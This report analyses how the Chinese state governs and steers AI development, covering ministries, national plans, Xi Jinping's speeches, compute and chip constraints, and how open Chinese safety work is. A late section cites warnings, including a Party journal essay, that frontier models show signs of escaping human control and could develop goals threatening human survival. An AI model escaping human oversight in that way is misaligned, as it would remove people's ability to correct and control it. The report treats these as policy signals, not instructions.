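# State Direction of AI in China: Deployment, Frontier Research and the Openness of Safety Work

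## How AI is governed in China, and what is in dispute

Private companies build most of China's artificial intelligence (AI), under a one-party state that plans for, subsidises, buys and regulates the technology. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a US House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by several months or more, and that developers from Japan to Africa were building on them because they perform well at little or no cost. Foreign observers often conclude that Beijing cares more about deploying AI than about advancing it, and that state control keeps Chinese work on AI safety hidden, but other specialists dispute both claims.

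China had no single national AI law as of November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report on official plans to speed up work on one. Instead it has several kinds of rules, which Kwan Yee Ng sorted from most to least binding in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*. Binding regulations cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative services such as chatbots. Voluntary technical standards add detail, and provinces and cities make their own policies, some of which the central government later adopts nationwide.

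### Who decides what

Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy written after the US-China summit of May 2026, cautions that outsiders see its turf wars only dimly. The division of labour on paper is clearer:

| Body | Role in AI |
|---|---|
| Communist Party leadership and Party commissions | Set political direction and approve major steps |
| State Council (the cabinet) | Issues the main national plans, including AI Plus, the 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy |
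| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency | Coordinates AI policy across ministries, leads AI Plus, plans computing infrastructure |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules; registers models and requires tests before launch |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Handles industrial uses and standards; its research academy, CAICT, tests models |
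| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science and funds major research projects |
| Ministry of Commerce | Runs export controls |

The Party holds the real power over every state body in the table, but the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC write most of the detailed rules. Some of these bodies have both Party and state roles. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which puts the regulator close to the top leadership. The leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and Sheehan cannot say how well it works.

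Several agencies often issue a policy jointly. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and the education and commerce ministries among its issuing bodies. The police and intelligence ministries also have their own interests in cybersecurity. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) finds that nobody in Beijing has both the skill to evaluate the most capable models and the authority to act on the result, and that the same is true in Washington. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing institutions. It does no testing itself, though several of its members do.

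*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces how the balance among these bodies has shifted since 2017. The science ministry led after the State Council issued its first national AI plan that year. The CAC took over from 2020, when the leadership felt technologically strong and was disciplining its internet companies. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and China seemed to be behind. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 would have made developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections, companies lobbied, and the final version that July was milder, with the NDRC listed second among the signatories. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which the leadership tightens control when it feels confident about China's technology and turns to growth policy when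 China looks weak. Eight years is a short period from which to infer a cycle, but the 2023 episode is stronger evidence that companies and academics could change a rule the regulator had already drafted.

Local governments compete to host AI companies, hand out subsidies and turn Beijing's slogans into numerical targets. Liaoning, a province of old heavy industry, for example, aims to have an AI sector worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

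Among the developers, Alibaba (shopping and cloud computing), Tencent (the WeChat app) and ByteDance (TikTok) are large internet groups. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, which also goes by Z.ai, are younger and smaller. Not all of them are entirely private, since several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. Every company needs the CAC's clearance before it can offer a model to the Chinese public. Alex Colville, who toured the labs in 2026 and wrote Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, thinks that they side with the growth-minded NDRC but depend on the CAC for their permits. A single unnamed source suggested to him that the CAC was holding back for the time being.

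### Some terms, and one untranslatable word

Frontier research, which includes basic theory, aims to extend what the most capable general AI models can do. Applied deployment puts existing AI to work in policing, factories, logistics, offices and public services. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy. A country can be good at invention but poor at diffusion, or the reverse. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models; US export controls have made it scarce in China. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone may download, run and alter. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) points out that the developer may still keep the training data and the development process private.

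The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is harder to translate than any of these terms because it covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from attack or disorder. A 2023 draft by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, requires a company to complete an *anquan* assessment before it launches a chatbot. To an English reader, "safety assessment" suggests tests for dangerous medical advice, while "security assessment" suggests checks for hacking or threats to the state. The committee's English title uses "security". CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), uses "safety" because its translator judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. The draft lists 31 risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. It also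 gives guidance on how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system.

The statement "China requires safety tests of every public chatbot" is true but can mislead, because the tests also cover political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that political security comes first. In the 2025 version of the standard, violations of "core socialist values" head the list of risks, and developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. The article criticises Sheehan and Scott Singer, both of the Carnegie Endowment, for seeing convergence with Western concerns. Sheehan grants that the CAC spent most of its time on political content, but says that over roughly two years it has widened its focus to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. Both accounts can be right, because they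 describe different documents. The political risks are in the standard, which requires a test bank, while loss of control appears in a 2025 framework from TC260 and the state's cybersecurity emergency centre. That framework classifies risks and is now guiding the writing of new technical standards.

### Three audiences for safety information

Whether Chinese safety work is "open" depends on who is examining it. The public can read only what a developer publishes, but the state can demand unpublished information. Outside researchers with access to a model can run their own tests, regardless of what its developer has published.

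TC260's 2023 draft standard requires chatbot providers to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. A provider must state on its homepage which people and uses the service suits and whether it runs on another company's model. Users must also be able to find the service's limitations and a summary of how it works. Before launch, the provider must send the regulator an assessment against every provision of the standard, with supporting evidence.

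DeepSeek is an example of all three. Researchers anywhere can download its models and examine them. It must file with the CAC to offer a model in China. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it has published no safety framework, a set of rules for which risks it tests and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.

The split also exists in the United States. Asia Society describes a US executive order of June 2026 that sets up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of advanced models and invites developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. Officials also reportedly told CAISI, the US government's main centre for testing AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. The public would then learn less about these models even as the government learned more.

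### The argument in four links

The case that China neglects the frontier and hides its safety work runs like this:

1. The Chinese state steers AI.
2. It steers towards use.
3. Frontier research suffers as a result.
4. Safety work is therefore less open.

Each step needs its own evidence, and a writer can accept one without the next.

An essay in American Affairs accepts that the state steers AI. It says Beijing made a deliberate judgement about where the benefits will fall and is organising the many parts of the state to support industry accordingly. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft comparison with the United States, also finds Beijing more active than Washington in coordinating companies. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on China's new five-year plan, Charles Sun argues that the state makes alignment with its goals the cheapest option for firms rather than ordering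 them to build particular models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* similarly finds that state support for open-weight models has been substantial but is not the only cause of their success.

Firms and planners may want the same thing for different reasons. Sun's own example is DeepSeek, which gives its models away because a company short of compute can compete on efficiency, and this happens to suit the government. A company acting in line with the plan is therefore weak evidence that the state is steering it. Stronger evidence would be a company changing course, to its own disadvantage, after an order or a subsidy. Companies ignoring a stated priority without consequence would be evidence against steering.

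Chan says that Chinese policymakers want AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. ChinaTalk staged a debate in early 2025 on whether China is racing to AGI and gave the win to the sceptic, mainly on the strength of government policy. It also quoted the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu saying that AGI was their goal. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the contrast between an American focus on the frontier and a Chinese focus on diffusion is real, but argues that it obscures deeper questions, including whether either country can diffuse the technology.

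Targets and budgets would be better evidence than speeches of whether Chinese policy tilts towards use. Money spread thinly over applications would suggest that it does, while money for large, concentrated training projects would count against it. Martin Chorzempa points out in the DigiChina forum that the American AI Action Plan also aims to speed up both development and diffusion, so a Chinese document full of applications does not by itself show an unusual preference.

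Fewer writers argue outright that state direction harms frontier research. Singer and Sheehan worry that renewed control could in future constrain the kind of innovation that produced DeepSeek's breakthrough. Colville, in Lingua Sinica, thinks the old line that America innovates and China imitates is still useful, except for robots, image models and efficiency, but Colville's evidence is that Chinese labs take their cues from Silicon Valley, not that officials hold them back. Chan rejects the simple version of that line, arguing that Chinese labs publish genuine innovations and that their emphasis on efficiency and adoption reflects shortages of compute and capital as well as Beijing's priorities. Ben Murphy, again in the DigiChina forum, describes nearly the reverse problem, in which state universities and institutes make discoveries that companies fail to turn into products.

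Showing that the Chinese state's preference for applications has held back frontier research would require evidence that officials moved researchers, money or chips away from frontier work that would otherwise have gone ahead. A lag behind American models is not enough, because export controls would produce one under any Chinese policy. If the lag widens and narrows with the supply of chips, the state's preference for applications is probably not the main cause.

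American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) supports the claim of secrecy. Among thirty companies, 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), however, finds that Chinese firms have a stronger baseline of accountability than Western firms on some measures, because China has binding rules on content labels and incident reports. Both findings can be correct, since the first concerns what companies publish, while incident reports may go only to the state.

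Even a clear gap in publication would not show that state control caused it. Chinese companies need to be compared with companies that also disclose little but have no Chinese regulator. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which grades safety practice as a whole, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France fail alongside DeepSeek, while Alibaba and Z.ai score slightly above all three. Companies can therefore have poor safety practices without Chinese state control, and companies under the same Chinese rules differ from one another. Some companies may also publish little because they have done little safety work. Technicians at Moonshot told Colville that they saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when they had so little compute. The best evidence that state control limits publication would be an official instruction to withhold safety results, or a company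 that published less once the state took an interest in it. A Chinese company that published a full safety framework and kept its permits would be strong evidence against this.

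## Policy documents and speeches: what the state asks for

China's first national AI plan dates from July 2017, and it already contains most of what the leadership has asked for since. In the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, although it ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents. The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

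The State Council set numerical targets only for industry. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The council's goals for theory were qualitative: "important progress" by 2020, "major breakthroughs" by 2025 and a "more mature" system by 2030. The council gave priority to basic research that might "trigger paradigmatic change in AI", but it also wanted theory with "clear applied objectives" and a market "oriented toward application".

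Ministries then wrote shorter plans to carry this one out. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018) translates a plan from the industry ministry that included some concrete measures of progress. In 2025, the State Council again issued a broad text and the ministries issued more detailed ones.

### Two speeches by Xi Jinping

About every six weeks, the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, hears an outside expert lecture on one subject, and then Xi speaks. State media publish a summary, which also serves as a signal to lower officials. Two of these sessions have dealt with AI. ChinaTalk points out that later policies sometimes quote the summaries, and that a 2021 industry ministry document on blockchain quoted one from a 2019 session.

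DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) translates an October 2018 summary of Xi's remarks. Xi wanted scientists to charge into the "no man's land" beyond the existing frontier and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. In the same passage, he asked for a path "guided by demand and driven by the market", with research and industry supporting each other. He then listed uses in schools, hospitals, housing, elder care, government decisions and public security.

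By the second session, in April 2025, DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) has "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications" in its headline, but Xi's first specific demand was for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. He then turned to China's data, industries and market. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

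The request for monitoring, warning and emergency systems reappeared almost word for word in AI Plus four months later, and again in the 2026 five-year plan, so at least part of the speech went into policy. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, trace similar mechanisms back to ethics guidelines from 2021, so the request was not entirely new.

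### AI Plus and the plans beneath it

As late as July 2025, Singer and Sheehan described AI Plus as "more like a policy meme", a rallying cry that gave no ministry a specific job. The full text came the next month. In the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the cabinet asks for AI in six areas:

- **Science and technology:** large scientific models, shared datasets and faster discovery, with some attention to philosophy and the social sciences.
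- **Industry:** AI in design, testing, production, farming and services.
- **Consumption:** assistants and companionship apps, AI phones, connected cars and robots.
- **Livelihoods:** new ways of working, teaching aids, help with diagnosis, elder care.
- **Governance:** city management, government paperwork, disaster response, early warning for public security and environmental monitoring.
- **Global cooperation:** open-source technology, help for poorer countries, and the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

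Eight supporting measures follow, covering models, data, compute, test sites for applications, open-source software, talent, funding and law, and safety. Frontier research falls under the measure on models, in which the State Council wants more basic theory, parallel exploration of several technical paths, and new model architectures.

The headline targets are for adoption of "intelligent terminals" and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables; agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. For 2035 the State Council sets no percentage, only the goal that China will have "fully entered" an intelligent economy and society. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney notes that the government has not explained how to measure adoption. A province that counted every new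 phone with a built-in assistant would reach 70% much sooner than one that counted factories with AI on the production line.

The ministries' plans are more specific. Eight central bodies finished the opinions on AI and manufacturing in December 2025 and posted them in January 2026. In CSET's translation, manufacturers should have three to five general-purpose large models in deep use by 2027, and the country should have 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications to copy. The appendices go into cement kiln firing, yarn tension in textile mills and ship welding. Only half a sentence covers frontier research. It calls for laboratories to explore brain-inspired intelligence and world models (systems that learn to simulate their surroundings), but gives no number of laboratories or deadline. An education plan followed in April 2026, and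 it also cites AI Plus as part of its basis, as CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026) shows.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, China's legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan (DigiChina, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026). Arcesati, in a comment for the Berlin think tank MERICS, *China's next five-year bet on AI*, sees an "all-in embrace". But Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had seven of the world's 28 smartest language models. The word count doesn't show which reading is right, because it measures how many policies involve AI, not how much the planners expect of it.

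The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, repeats the six areas of AI Plus and aims to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". It also places AI first among eight fields of frontier science. The tasks in that field are high-performance chips, basic software, work on the foundations of models, and research on algorithms for decision-making and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs). A later chapter calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

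### Which goals carry numbers

| Text | Numbers for industry or use | Frontier goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025, 1 trillion in 2030 | Major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025, world-leading theory by 2030; dates but no numbers |
| AI Plus (2025) | Terminals and agents above 70% by 2027, above 90% by 2030 | Basic theory, new architectures; no number |
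| AI and manufacturing (2026) | 3–5 general models in deep use, 1,000 agents, 100 datasets, 500 applications by 2027 | World models, brain-inspired AI; no number |
| 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | Chips, interpretability, paths to general AI; no number |

No frontier AI goal in these texts has a figure comparable to the 70% and 90% targets. The closest is the goal of three to five general-purpose models, which measures use in factories rather than what the models can do. The five-year plan also calls for research and development spending to grow by more than 7% a year, but that target covers all fields, not just AI. It is also classed as "anticipatory", unlike the binding targets for carbon emissions and grain.

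Breakthroughs are hard to express as percentages, so the lack of numerical targets for frontier AI research is weaker evidence than it seems. The other sciences in the five-year plan make a better comparison. Most of them also lack percentages, but the plan names specific things to build or do, including a fault-tolerant quantum computer, fusion experiments that burn deuterium and tritium, and a deep-sea space station. Under AI, it names chips and software, which serve hospitals and factories as much as frontier labs. The exception is a frontier goal listed under brain science, translated by EUCLERA as building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The plan sets no date or measure of success for it.

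### Two readings of the same passages

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, says the April 2025 speech confirms that Beijing prioritizes the use of AI. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Loke argues that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through adoption, "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". The state supports the field but expects the market to deliver the breakthroughs, which Loke says helps explain why, after ChatGPT, the government worked on access to compute and data across the country rather than putting its main resources behind a few hand-picked AGI companies.

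In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, rejects the view that China's AI policy puts applications first. He describes deployment and frontier breakthroughs as "two inseparable pillars" of the policy. In his account, deployment brings the Party legitimacy and commercial value, while frontier breakthroughs reduce dependence on foreign technology and open a path to AGI under Chinese control. He says the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products at scale.

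In the 2018 speech, Xi asked for frontier theory and market-driven application together and wanted each to help the other, which fits Johnson's account well. Johnson also claims that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", but readers cannot check this against the text.

The April 2025 summary is harder to interpret. Its headline supports Loke's reading, while the order of Xi's demands supports Johnson's. Johnson's conclusion that Xi gave the two aims "equal weight" seems fair. Paul Triolo of Asia Society, in the same forum as Loke, also saw ambition in the passage on chips, which he read as "game on for AI supremacy". But chips are weak evidence either way, because a country needs them both to run models in offices and to train new ones. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the summary doesn't mention large language models, agents or AGI, and that the invited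 lecturer, Zheng Nanning, made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the areas that were booming. He was an odd choice if AGI was already central to the strategy. Toner cautions that the summary is only one brief glimpse of the Party's thinking.

Johnson reads too much into AI Plus. He writes that it urged companies to adopt operating logics "rooted in general intelligence". The sentence in the State Council's text is about companies whose architecture and operations rest on AI. It does not include the word "general", and the rest of the document does not mention AGI. Johnson also treats the emphasis on terminals and agents as a sign that frontier capabilities are central, which may be true of agents but is a stretch for terminals such as smart watches.

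The five-year plan came out after Johnson wrote and moved somewhat toward his position. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johnson quotes the same Chinese term, 通用人工智能, from a line about mathematical models in the 2017 plan, so whether the five-year plan was first depends on what counts as a mention. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, gives the mention less weight. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, she points out that the government's 2026 work report, which covers the year's tasks, left AGI out. She also thinks the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", because it stresses a tool with many uses, while American definitions stress a human-like mind.

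That ambiguity affects Johnson's best evidence, which is local, because local officials evidently use the term for both frontier research and applications. The city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI in 2020 and in 2023 promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025. These look like frontier research. In December 2023, however, Inner Mongolia and Anhui used the same term for contests for innovative applications, and Anhui offered some winners subsidies if they set up in the province.

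Officials do not treat frontier research and diffusion as rivals in any of these texts, which supports Johnson, so it is wrong to describe the leadership as indifferent to the frontier. But nearly all the numerical targets with deadlines are for industry and use, which supports Loke. Costigan probably describes the official position best in the 2025 forum, saying that policymakers are "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms.

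### Control and growth

Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which the Chinese government favours control over AI in confident times and growth in weak ones. They count four eras: heavy investment with little regulation from 2017 to early 2020, a crackdown until late 2022, a period of catching up until early 2025, and a "Crossroads Era" since DeepSeek's success. The choice between control and growth is separate from the choice between frontier research and deployment, because a government can relax its rules to help frontier labs or to help hospitals adopt chatbots.

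The economy is the other driver in Singer and Sheehan's account. In 2021 it grew by 8.4%, strong enough for the government to risk punishing technology companies. In 2022, the year of ChatGPT, growth fell to 3.1%, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, a month before the regulator softened its chatbot rules. The theory is difficult to test because technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, so either could explain the changes in policy. The two diverged that year, when DeepSeek gave leaders a model to be proud of but first-quarter venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was down by almost half on a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tighter control and declined to predict how far it would go.

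Later texts have not settled the matter. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence in the five-year plan. One recalled that five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. The theory predicts that such confidence will bring tighter rules, and the plan does call for stronger algorithm registration and security assessment. Officials are also preparing broader AI legislation. But the planners want AI throughout the economy too, and AI Plus calls for an "inclusive and prudent" approach to regulation. A supporter could find both phases of the cycle in these documents, which is a reason to be careful with the theory.

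### The *Qiushi* essay

Official warnings about AI have become stronger over the same period. In 2017 the State Council worried about jobs, privacy and social stability. Wagner and Zhou found that the leadership first called AI risks "unprecedented" in April 2025, although Xi named no particular technology or scenario.

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the American AI developer, warned that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Beijing dismissed Silicon Valley's alarm as "fearmongering" and was more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart, according to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a news report the paper published the day before, described Chinese policymakers as already preparing for some of the same risks.

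Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a much blunter essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that the essay also raises the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", roughly AI improving itself faster and faster. AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst".

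Matt Sheehan calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, but that does not make the essay policy. jacquesthibs notes that it may be only the journal's view and that it does not call for slowing down. The essay is therefore easier to reconcile with the September position than it seems, since a government can believe that AI might threaten human survival and still object to American alarm about it. The same language in a State Council document or a binding rule would be a clearer sign of a policy shift, as happened with Xi's request for monitoring and emergency systems.

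### Orders, money and results

Policy texts are good evidence of priorities but much poorer evidence of spending. They show which goals the leadership attached to a date or a number, and which ministry it put in charge. In AI Plus, the State Council asks for more fiscal support and "patient capital" without naming a sum, so the text doesn't show how much would go to basic theory and how much to smart factories.

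It is equally hard to tell from these documents and speeches how far they are obeyed. USSC notes that AI Plus leaves regions and institutions free to adapt it to their conditions, and Ben Murphy of CSET finds the five-year plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Results have differed even under a single plan. USSC credits Made in China 2025, the industrial policy of 2015, with success in electric vehicles, rail equipment and renewable power, but finds a more mixed record in aviation and chips.

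When the state repeats a request, it can be a sign that the earlier one was not met. The previous five-year plan had already asked for companies to lead innovation, and the new one has a full chapter on the subject, which Murphy reads as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse. Frontier research may be a similar case. The State Council promised major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025, and in April of that year Xi was still asking the Politburo for them.

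## Spending, chips and company control: how far the state steers the leading developers

Chinese AI companies have much less money and computing power than American ones, which could push them towards applications even if the government had no preference. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a US congressional commission's finding that AI spending in 2025 came to $350 billion or more at the four largest American technology companies, but to under $40 billion in total at their Chinese equivalents. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan's testimony. Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

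The size of the gap depends on what one counts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. DC Journal, in an opinion piece, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of $70 billion in capital spending by Chinese cloud companies that year, nearly double the commission's figure. The Next Web (2026) reports a much wider gap, citing a 23-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese private investment from Stanford's annual AI Index. That ratio leaves out government money, so it understates China's funding.

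Compute is a more direct measure of what a lab can attempt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to potential investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July, though DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine. In Cheung and Wang's account, Liang said that China has only 5% of US compute, which puts it two years behind. But Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, a news report based on minutes of the meeting, applies the 5% figure to DeepSeek alone, compared with the leading American companies.

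Zhang's version fits the other evidence better. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production data, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. China's compute would then be about 14% of the American total. The true share could be higher, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds because much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

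### Who keeps the chips scarce

US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best American chips and Chinese factories from buying the machines needed to make comparable ones. Huawei, the main domestic supplier, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, and each Huawei chip is much weaker. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's immediate problem is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

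The Chinese government has added to the shortage. In May 2026, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten large Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast reported that the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) connects the delay to Beijing's push for home-grown hardware. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, likewise describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips in order to become self-reliant.

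The H200 delay is the best evidence here that officials have held back frontier research, because they kept powerful chips from companies that could have trained models on them. But it is weak evidence that officials prefer applications to research, since the same chips would also have run AI services for factories and hospitals, and officials apparently wanted to build up Huawei.

Companies have found other ways to get compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's total compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Chinese developers also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which Epoch's estimate excludes.

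The US moved to restrict the rentals in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, data centres need a licence for advanced chips they use to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement, along with action on smuggling and H200 licences, would widen the US lead in compute from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead could be 5 to 17 times, depending on how many chips China makes. A more permissive US policy would reduce it to 3 to 5 times. These are scenarios, but they show how much China's position depends on US policy and Huawei's chip production.

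### The state's levers

The Chinese state has at least five ways to influence developers:

- Investment funds. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round in May 2026, according to Zhang.
- Local subsidies. Anhui's offer to contest winners who set up in the province is one example. ITIF (2024), an American think tank, concluded that state-directed funds were helping promising firms in regions that private investors neglected.
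- Computing centres. The industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*.
- State-backed laboratories. The city of Beijing has supported the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence since 2020, which gives officials a way to fund frontier research without going through a company.
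- Control over sales of companies. Beijing ordered Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents, to be undone.

The planned spending on computing centres averages about $106 billion a year, a sixth of what the four American companies intend to spend in 2026. China's existing capacity is also modest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Epoch's production estimates imply that Huawei will make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek would need the equivalent of about half that year's output.

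DeepSeek has both private and state-backed investors. In the May round it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion, more than any other investor, and Tencent, the battery maker CATL and JD.com also took part. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes the arrangement as keeping Liang in control. Tencent and CATL also backed the company's latest round, which *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) puts at $15 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* found some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. State-backed investors therefore own part of DeepSeek, but they bought in after the company had become well known using money from Liang's hedge fund.

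Manus is a clearer case of compulsion. The company had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed, just after Christmas 2025, to buy it for more than $2 billion. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, published soon afterwards, noted that the Chinese government could still block the deal. The government later ordered the deal reversed, against the wishes of both buyer and seller, which is strong evidence of state power. But it was deciding who could own the company, not what its engineers should work on. The case could still affect research indirectly, since founders who cannot count on selling to an American buyer have more reason to seek Chinese capital, including from state funds.

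There is little sign that officials have used these levers to concentrate resources in one frontier project. Liang complained to the investors that China has "far too many" companies building foundation models and that resources are spread thin, while the United States has perhaps three. Zhang says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, which is roughly 1% of China's total if Epoch's median estimate is right. The AI Futures Project argues that the compute available to a single project matters more than a national total, and that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better. A government determined to reach the frontier first would have a strong reason to concentrate them.

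### How much support, according to Congress

In a November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe a heavily subsidised industry in which leading Chinese developers sustain large losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute, and sell at prices American companies struggle to match. The committees are an interested party. One heading in their recommendations is "Build the American Alternative", and they consulted American frontier developers, who compete with the companies under investigation.

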